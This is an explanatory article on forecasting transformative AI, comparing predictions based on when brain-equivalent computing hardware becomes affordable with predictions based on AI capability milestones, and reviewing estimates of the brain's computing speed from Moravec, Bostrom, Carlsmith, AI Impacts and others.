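# Brain-equivalent computing hardware and task milestones as predictors of transformative AI

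## What the two kinds of forecast try to predict

Forecasters have mostly used two methods to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will change society on a large scale. The first is to estimate how many calculations the human brain performs each second, then predict when a computer that fast will become affordable. The second is to record what AI systems can do, such as win at Go or finish a programming job that takes a person a day, and extend that record into the future. Anyone who wants warning of a large social change therefore has to decide whether to watch the price of computing or what AI can do.

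Both kinds of forecast predict a stand-in for some later event that people care about more. Cheap chips have no effect until someone uses them, and a win at Go has little direct effect outside the game. The usefulness of each stand-in depends on how closely its date tracks the date of the later event.

### The basic terms

The later event is usually *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy stressed in a separate note that it meant a much more extreme change than people usually mean by a "transformative technology."

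*Human-level AI* is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do at least as well as they do. The literature also uses similar terms, mainly *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), whose definitions vary from author to author. These terms all describe what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. A machine could in principle have these abilities for years before the world changed much.

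A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and *FLOP/s* is the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day. *Training compute* is the total computation used to create an AI system, measured in FLOP. *Running compute* is the computation the finished system needs each second, measured in FLOP/s. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten.

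*Hardware parity* is the point at which a computer can perform as many operations per second as a human brain, at no more than a stated cost. It covers only the compute needed to run a system. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, calls this "human-level hardware" and sets the cost limit at the cost of running a human brain. The many estimates of how much computing a brain does differ by many orders of magnitude. Human-level AI also requires software that uses the hardware as efficiently as a brain would. The *software lag* is the time from hardware parity to the arrival of that software, and it is negative if the software is ready before the hardware is cheap enough.

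A *capability milestone* is a stated level of performance on a specific task or set of tasks. Milestones range from beating a Go champion to doing every job in an accounting office.

### What makes a milestone useful

A good milestone has to meet four conditions: forecasters can predict its date, people can tell when it has arrived, the delay between it and the outcome is short or at least well known, and it comes early enough for somebody to act on it.

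Hardware's main advantage as a forecasting target is its predictability. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought it was easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in 20 years than which kind of chip will supply it. Buyers want computation and care little how they get it, so the incentives to lower its price persist even when chip designs change. In 2016, capability forecasters had few comparable trends to extrapolate, though researchers now measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

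No clear event would mark the moment when hardware reached parity with the brain. The 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* takes the atomic bomb as its model of a good milestone, because nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded once a bomb went off. Anyone can look up the price of a chip, but nobody knows how much computing it takes to match the brain, and in 2017 AI Impacts put the chance that parity had already happened at 30%. Some policymakers prefer thresholds in training compute, which are easier to check, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call such thresholds crude in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The same amount of computing can produce systems of different ability, developers can stay just under a limit, and the relevant figures are often company secrets.

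Capability milestones can also fail this test if they are broad enough. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a milestone for AI research called "adequacy". AI systems would reach it when they could first keep making progress in the field, however slowly, without any human researchers. Cotra thought they might conceivably have reached it already. No company would run the experiment that could settle this, because it would have to hand its research over to AI systems that could barely do it.

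McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the link between milestone and outcome in *Conditional Trees*. They asked eight skilled generalist forecasters how likely various events were, and how much each event would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. An event has a high "value of information" on this measure only if it has a real chance of happening and would shift the estimate. Popular questions from forecasting websites scored low. Learning the result of a well-known bet on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, would remove on average 0.27% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and a question about parity between human and machine intelligence scored 0.14%. The best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%.

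The Turing-test bet illustrates how a milestone can be famous, well specified and quite likely to happen, yet nearly useless as a predictor. The forecasters gave the machine a 40 to 50% chance of passing, but the bet scored low because a pass would hardly have changed their minds about extinction. The percentages deserve little weight, since there were only eight forecasters and extinction is a much narrower outcome than transformative AI.

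Cotra has also written in Planned Obsolescence about "self-sufficient" AI, meaning a population of AI systems, with its chips, power plants and robots, that could go on copying itself if every human died. This milestone clearly bears on catastrophe, but it comes late. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra expected weaker milestones to be more directly relevant for policymaking, such as how many people a given population of AI systems would still need to sustain it.

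### A date plus a lag

The tests of predictability and delay fit into one line of arithmetic. Let *M* be the date of the milestone, *L* the lag between it and the outcome, and *D* the date of the outcome. Then

$$D = M + L$$

and the uncertainty about the outcome is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(M) + \mathrm{Var}(L) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M, L).$$

Variance measures how widely the plausible dates spread around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses that spread in years. The covariance between the milestone date and the lag is positive if later milestones tend to go with longer lags, and negative if they tend to go with shorter ones.

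Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster can watch for the year when a certain amount of computing power costs $1,000. Price trends put that at 2030, with a standard deviation of only 2 years, but the lag from there to large social change averages 20 years with a standard deviation of 12. Alternatively, the forecaster can watch for the first AI system to hold down an office job for six months without help. The best guess for that is 2045, give or take 6 years, and the lag averages 5 years, give or take 2. Both routes lead to 2050. If the covariance is zero in each case, the standard deviations of the outcome date are

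$$\sqrt{2^2 + 12^2} \approx 12.2 \text{ years (price)}, \qquad \sqrt{6^2 + 2^2} \approx 6.3 \text{ years (office job)}.$$

The two-standard-deviation range for the arrival of transformative AI, centered on 2050, is 2026 to 2074 when predicted from the price milestone and 2037 to 2063 when predicted from the office-job milestone. The forecaster knows the date of the price milestone three times as precisely as that of the office-job milestone, but the resulting forecast of transformative AI is about half as precise. Better price data would barely help, since knowing exactly when the computing reaches $1,000 would only cut the standard deviation from 12.2 years to 12. However, the office-job milestone gives about five years' notice when it arrives and the price milestone about twenty, so somebody who needs a decade to prepare may have to use the less precise predictor.

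For hardware parity, the covariance between the parity date and the remaining lag is probably negative. As AI Impacts points out, if either hardware or software is better than the brain's, the other can be worse and the result may still be human-level AI. If parity comes late, programmers will have had more years to improve their methods, so the remaining lag should be shorter. A negative covariance reduces the total variance, which seems to help anyone forecasting from hardware.

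It isn't. Suppose software progress alone decides when the outcome arrives. Then every year by which parity slips takes exactly one year off the lag, the covariance equals −Var(*M*), and the expected outcome date stays where it was. More generally, if the relationship is roughly linear, a one-year slip in the milestone moves the expected outcome by

$$1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M, L)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \text{ years}.$$

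With zero covariance, that is a full year. In the software-only case it is zero, and the date of hardware parity has no predictive value, even if it is known exactly. Shared causes have the opposite effect. For instance, a collapse in investment would slow both the fall in chip prices and the improvement of software, which would widen the spread. AI Impacts said they did not know how the contributions of hardware and software compare, but reasoned that if hardware matters far more, parity and human-level AI should arrive at about the same time. Much of the dispute between the two methods is over whether hardware does matter far more.

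### Which outcome, and for what purpose

So far *D* has stood for "the outcome," but forecasters define that outcome differently. Some predict when machines will have human-level ability, some when machines will take over a given share of paid work, and some when economic growth will jump. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often set this jump at a tenfold acceleration. Under Karnofsky's detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets any one of several conditions. AI could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind some epochal technology. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

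The choice of target greatly affects the forecast date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined their target as AI that replaces people in at least 50% of economically useful work. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018, asking when AI systems would collectively be able to do various shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median respondent saw an even chance of AI being able to do 50% of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 and 99% within 50, a difference of 40 years between the lowest and highest of these thresholds.

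The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts as much as its substance. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor." They attribute the gap to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but respondents may not have been making that distinction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a 2016 survey worded a similar pair of questions to be logically equivalent, and the medians were still 45 and 120 years.

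This vagueness mattered less when every version of the target was far off. By 2026 it had become a practical problem. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, attributes the problem to the unevenness of AI abilities. If AI had improved smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because its progress was uneven, serious people now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

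Unevenness also means that large effects can come before human-level AI. Karnofsky's concept of transformative AI allowed for this from the start. He suggested that a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many ordinary human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence (2019)* adds a category of "narrowly transformative" AI for practically irreversible change within one domain, such as warfare or education. Muehlhauser noted that if a threshold covers many occupations, a machine that reaches human level in the last of them will probably be far beyond human level in most of the others. Much of the change may therefore happen before forecasters would say that human-level AI has arrived.

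Muehlhauser addressed this by tailoring the definition to the question. He started with HLMI and listed what a machine must achieve to qualify, then showed how those conditions would change for someone worried about jobs or about humans losing control of AI.

| | General definition (HLMI) | Effects on the job market | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US government's list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis |
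| Standard to match | Median-skilled worker | Median-skilled worker | Worker at the 90th percentile of skill |
| Training time allowed | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Cost allowed | Up to 10,000 times the worker's | Same as the worker's | Any |

The bottom row matters most when choosing whether to track prices or abilities. A system that costs 10,000 times as much as a worker must become four orders of magnitude cheaper to match the worker's cost. In 2017 AI Impacts reported that hardware prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with a longer-run pace of tenfold every four years. If cheaper hardware had to close the whole gap, it would take 40 to 64 years at the slower pace and 16 at the faster one. An economist asking about jobs therefore has good reason to follow the price of running compute. For someone asking about loss of control, a single system counts even if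 it is extremely expensive to run, so the date to watch for is when any machine can first do the work.

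## How much computing the human brain is thought to do

To estimate when hardware will match the brain, forecasters first need a figure for the brain's operations per second. They have to infer it from anatomy and energy use, or from programs that already do some of the brain's work. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s.

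Most of the derivations start from the same simple picture of the brain. Its roughly 100 billion neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it can make that neuron more or less likely to fire.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs could already do something similar. About a million nerve fibers carry the retina's output to the brain. Moravec, a robotics researcher, took each fiber to report edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and put the retina's speed at about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

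$$10^6 \text{ fibers} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 10<sup>5</sup> and got 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. An instruction is not quite a FLOP. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted the figure to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s with a formula fitted to real computers. That difference is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

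Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain could apply itself to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were about evenly matched.

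This is a weak check, because nobody had measured the 1/30 figure. If the brain did 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, Kasparov's efficiency would have to be about 1/3,300, and the match does not rule that out. People can be far less efficient than that at tasks they did not evolve to do. Moravec put a person's capacity for general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. On the 10<sup>14</sup> estimate, the brain's efficiency at arithmetic would then be less than one part in 100 trillion.

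Moravec's retina calculation covers only the detection of edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated that two of these networks would need 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith suspected that the networks were inefficient, since some image classifiers process larger, color images using only about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

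Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds as much uncertainty again. Moravec scaled by size, but Anders Sandberg, who works on brain emulation, objected that the retina and the brain are built differently. He preferred to count neurons, which gives a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. Counting synapses gives a factor of 100,000 to a million. Depending on the factor used, scaling up Moravec's retina figure gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural-network figures gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.

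### Counting signals at synapses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom skipped the retina and counted signals across the whole brain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals crossing each synapse 100 times a second, and 5 bits of information per signal:

$$10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^3) \times 10^2 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17}.$$

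Bostrom counted a bit as an operation and rounded the result to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, about a thousand times Moravec's estimate.

Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than this but might be much lower. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a program could reproduce what a pool does without simulating most of its cells. Moravec's estimate already relies on this shortcut. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one, and it assumes very efficient programs that imitate neurons a thousand at a time. But Bostrom thought programmers might learn how to write such programs only after building a whole artificial brain without the shortcut. In that case, the first human-level AI would need computing power nearer the high figure,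 and the low figure would apply only to its successors.

The most doubtful input in Bostrom's estimate is the firing rate. Neurons can fire 100 times a second, but one study that Carlsmith cites found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Using those rates lowers Bostrom's estimate from 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> to between 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, which removes most of the disagreement with Moravec.

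Many other published estimates also multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. Carlsmith points out that their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because a flaw in the basic approach would make them all wrong.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used both approaches in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Scaling up from models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gave 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. Kurzweil, as quoted by Grace, believed 10<sup>16</sup> would be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence." For a simulation good enough to capture an individual's personality, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse, which raised the figure to 10<sup>19</sup>.

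### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's review of these estimates is the most thorough so far. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods.

The *mechanistic method* received the most weight. It estimates the computing needed to model the brain's machinery in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Plenty goes on inside a neuron, but it matters to the rest of the brain only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends. A model therefore has to get the signals right and can leave out or simplify everything else. The total has three parts:

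$$\text{FLOP/s} = \text{standard signaling} + \text{learning} + \text{other signaling}.$$

Standard signaling covers both the effect of a spike at a synapse and each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. For the synapses, Carlsmith multiplied their number by the firing rate and by the cost of one spike at one synapse:

$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1\text{ per second}) \times (1\text{ to }100\text{ FLOP}) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\text{ FLOP/s}.$$

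The low estimate of 1 FLOP covers a single addition, which changes the receiving neuron's voltage according to the strength of the synapse. The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for complications such as the gradual rise and fall of a spike's effect over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOP to compute.

Modeling one neuron's firing decisions takes between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s. The low figure is for a very simple artificial neuron updated every 10 milliseconds. The high figure is for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to think that level of detail unnecessary. Multiplying by 10<sup>11</sup> neurons gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for firing decisions across the whole brain.

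Learning, mostly changes in the strength of synapses, requires computing within the same range or below it. The brain also signals through slowly diffusing chemicals, electric fields and cells other than neurons. Carlsmith guessed that these would add little, since most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. The overall mechanistic estimate is therefore also 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith acknowledges that the matching ranges do not independently confirm one another, because they all start from the same baseline of 1 FLOP per spike plus a margin.

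The estimate would be too low if a program had to update every synapse at regular intervals instead of only when a spike arrives. At one update per millisecond, the synapses alone would need at least 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. There is also some evidence that single neurons are more complicated than simple models of them. One team trained a neural network to copy a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the network needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, the whole brain would need about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

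Carlsmith applied the method to a computer chip to show how it could give far too high an answer. Nvidia's V100, a processor used for AI, has about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> transistors and a clock that ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high. Counting spikes may overestimate the brain's computing in a similar way. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that a much smaller model could replace them. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall, but warned that the experts who agreed to talk may also have leaned toward lower numbers.

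Moravec's *functional method* is to find a part of the brain whose work a program can already do, then scale up the program's computing to the whole brain. Carlsmith tried it on the visual cortex, using an image classifier that takes about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so the classifier would need 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to keep up. It is harder to estimate how much of the visual cortex does the same job and how much better people are at it. If the job occupies 1% of the primary visual cortex, and matching people would take 1,000 times as much computing, the estimate for the whole brain is 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

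Carlsmith acknowledged making up these inputs and doubted that the percentage has a true value, suggesting that the question may be like asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Eric Drexler was more confident. He compared several AI systems with the matching brain functions and, according to AI Impacts, concluded that a machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

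The *limit method* uses physics to set an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so no conventional computer running on the same power could exceed 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

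This is not a strict limit on what it takes to match the brain, since the brain need not compute with anything like ordinary FLOPs, and in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. But there is no sign that the brain is that efficient. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, mainly because brain tissue uses so much energy and only partly because of Landauer's principle.

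The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how quickly a computer can search a large random network. AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal, multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and got 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. Eight supercomputers achieved roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it does about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

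AI Impacts valued this approach as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, but it is less independent than that description suggests. Like the mechanistic method, it starts with the number of synapses times the firing rate. It then multiplies by a ratio that reflects how engineers build supercomputers, so a different comparison machine gives a very different answer. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the review, Carlsmith describes a rough comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than a V100's, which would put the brain at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less.

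Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that a computer with the right software could match the brain's abilities at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and put the chance that it would need more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%. These are one person's judgments, and Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

### Copying the brain in more detail

The highest estimates are for a more demanding goal, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's internal workings closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing this would take at several levels of detail. Participants in a workshop on the subject thought three levels were the most plausible: simulating the spikes (10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s), the electrical behavior of the cells (10<sup>22</sup>), and their chemistry as well (10<sup>25</sup>).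 Tracking the random behavior of individual molecules would take 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | Robot vision, scaled up from the retina |
| Drexler | Under 10<sup>15</sup> | AI systems compared with brain functions |
| Kurzweil | 10<sup>16</sup> | Functional emulation of human intelligence |
| Bostrom | 10<sup>17</sup>, as a rough upper bound | Signals at synapses |
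| AI Impacts | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Communication speed (TEPS) |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Simplified models of synapses and neurons |
| Carlsmith, limit method | At most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | The brain's energy supply |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | Emulation of the spiking network |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical behavior | 10<sup>22</sup> | Emulation of the cells' electrical activity |
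| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry | 10<sup>25</sup> | Emulation that includes the cells' chemistry |

Neuroscientists have much better tools than they had in 2008. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, written as an update to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, points to advances such as expansion microscopy, which swells tissue to reveal finer detail, and optogenetics, which lets researchers control neurons with light. Better scans should help settle how many synapses the brain has, but the synapse count accounts for only about one order of magnitude of the disagreement. Most of the rest is about how much computing each synapse or neuron requires, which researchers cannot determine from a wiring diagram. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that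 behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

### What "equivalent to the brain" means

The table mixes answers to different questions, a problem Carlsmith explains with an analogy. Suppose someone wants to know how many bricks it will take to build a bridge across a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and might conclude that 100,000 are enough. But if the builder asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, the engineer can't answer without knowing what the builder means, for example whether the brick bridge must carry the same traffic or have the same shape.

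"Brain-equivalent" computing could mean the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. It could also mean the computing needed to perform them in a brain-like way, as an emulation must, which requires deciding how brain-like is enough. That decision largely explains the difference between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. A third meaning is the computing needed by a system that engineers could realistically find through design or training, which may be more than the most efficient possible system needs. Bostrom's worry about learning the shortcuts too late is an example. A forecaster mostly wants this third number, which depends on how good AI methods are at the time as well as on the brain.

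Carlsmith asked only how much computing would be *sufficient* for any cognitive task that a human brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper or solving competition mathematics problems. That amount could be more than is necessary. The brain evolved from slow, unreliable cells, within tight limits on size and energy, and with no chance to start again from scratch. Engineers have none of those constraints, so they may find ways to do the same work with less computing. Christiano expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks. If so, the amount necessary for those tasks would not be far below what the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

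Carlsmith's estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain assumes that the machine has enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep all its processors busy. A real machine might meet the FLOP/s target easily but have too little memory or connections that are too slow.

### Why nobody can say when parity arrives

Price trends might predict to within a few years when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but estimates of the amount needed to match the brain differ. If prices fall tenfold every four years, the thousandfold gap between Moravec's threshold and Bostrom's shifts the predicted date by 12 years. If they fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years, it shifts the date by 30 to 48 years.

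Hardware from 2020 illustrates how widely the estimates differ. A V100 cost about $10,000 and performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, so by Moravec's estimate a small business could already afford the computing power of a human brain. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but by the estimate for emulating the brain's electrical behavior, it was still 25,000 times too slow.

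The question of how much computing is enough to match the brain probably can't be settled before human-level AI exists. A human-level system running on 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would show that 10<sup>15</sup> is enough, but by then the milestone would no longer be useful as a warning. If machines of that speed are common and none of them matches a person, nobody can tell from the hardware alone whether the threshold is too low or the software is missing.

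Uncertainty about how much computing the brain does also prevents forecasters from learning much from the passage of time. In 2015 Grace placed the date of human-level hardware somewhere in a "half-century long haze" that the world had already entered. If researchers were sure that they had passed the threshold and human-level AI had not appeared, Grace argued, they could reject the theory that hardware is overwhelmingly important and expect human-level AI later. But a year without human-level AI is evidence against that theory only to the extent that the threshold is likely to have been passed already.

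## Turning a brain estimate into a date

To turn an estimate of the brain's speed into a date, a forecaster also has to decide how much a buyer would pay for a machine that fast, and find out what computing costs now and how quickly it is getting cheaper. Any of these can move the date by a decade or more.

### The AI Impacts formula

In 2017 AI Impacts combined the numbers in one line:

$$T = \log_R\left(\frac{H}{C}\right)$$

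*T* is the number of years until hardware parity. *C* is today's hardware performance per dollar, in FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, and *H* is the level required for parity. *R* is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. The logarithm gives the years of growth needed to get from *C* to *H*. If *C* is already larger than *H*, *T* is negative and parity is in the past.

For the brain's speed, AI Impacts used 10<sup>16</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, from its comparison of how fast brains and supercomputers move information. For the price, it assumed that a person's work costs very roughly $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years. A machine that runs day and night for three years and costs as much per hour as the person may therefore cost

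$$\$100 \times 24 \times 365 \times 3 \approx \$2.6 \text{ million}.$$

Dividing the speeds by this price gives an *H* of 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> to 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 offered 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>10</sup>. *R* was between 1.16 (tenfold every 16 years) and 1.78 (tenfold every four). The earliest and latest dates come from

$$\log_{1.16}\frac{4 \times 10^{9}}{3 \times 10^{10}} \approx -14 \quad\text{and}\quad \log_{1.16}\frac{1.3 \times 10^{11}}{3 \times 10^{8}} \approx 41,$$

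or from 14 years in the past to 41 years ahead.

Both ends of the range use the slowest growth rate, because slower growth lengthens *T* in either direction. Using this rate is reasonable for the future but odd for the past, since AI Impacts believed that prices had fallen faster over the longer run. With tenfold growth every four years, the range narrows to between 3.5 years before 2017 and 10.5 years after.

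AI Impacts also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. The results ranged from −14 to 22 years for the same brain estimates, and from −31 to 99 years for a much wider set. AI Impacts weighted the first version at 60% and the second at 40%. This produced its 30% chance that parity had already happened, a 45% chance that it had not yet happened but would by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. AI Impacts was not confident in these figures.

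Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s changes the answer a lot. At $2.6 million, parity requires only

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2.6 \times 10^{6}} \approx 4 \times 10^{8} \text{ FLOP/s per dollar},$$

which nearly all of the 2017 price range already met. Even the most expensive hardware in that range was less than two years short at the slow growth rate.

Older price data put the crossing even earlier. In a chart that Ponce made from the data of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the best graphics chip of 2008 offered about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per dollar. That is just above the threshold, so on Carlsmith's figure parity arrived by about 2008. This slightly overstates the hardware's performance per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which uses the same dataset, counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling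 or infrastructure.

### From 2015 prices to 2026 prices

Two years before AI Impacts published its formula, Grace did a similar calculation, estimating that running one FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10<sup>-13</sup>. Running a brain would then cost $3 an hour on Moravec's estimate and $1,000 on Kurzweil's. For Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels of emulation, it would cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

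The range from $3 to $1 trillion spans about 11.5 orders of magnitude. Grace expected prices to fall tenfold every four years, so the range covers about 46 years of progress. On that trend, a machine matching Moravec's estimate had already become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. A machine matching Kurzweil's estimate would do so around 2019, and machines running the three emulations would in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

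Grace's extrapolation to $100 an hour in 2027 has held up well so far. According to Epoch AI, the best price-performance available is 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar, for Google's TPU v6e chip. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, that is about 2.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s per dollar, roughly 700 times what a dollar bought at Grace's 2015 price. Chips for the emulation that needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would then cost about $170 an hour, with their price spread over three years. At the slower rate that AI Impacts reported in 2017, price-performance would have improved only 5 to 14 times since 2015.

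This price is also above AI Impacts' entire range for *H*. AI Impacts judges parity by the purchase price of hardware that competes with a $100-an-hour worker, and by that standard parity has happened.

However, few buyers get 2.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s for a dollar. Most of the money spent on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which sells its chips at a high profit margin, and no chip runs at its theoretical top speed all the time. Part of the improvement since 2015 also comes from counting operations on shorter, less precise numbers, which AI chips process fastest.

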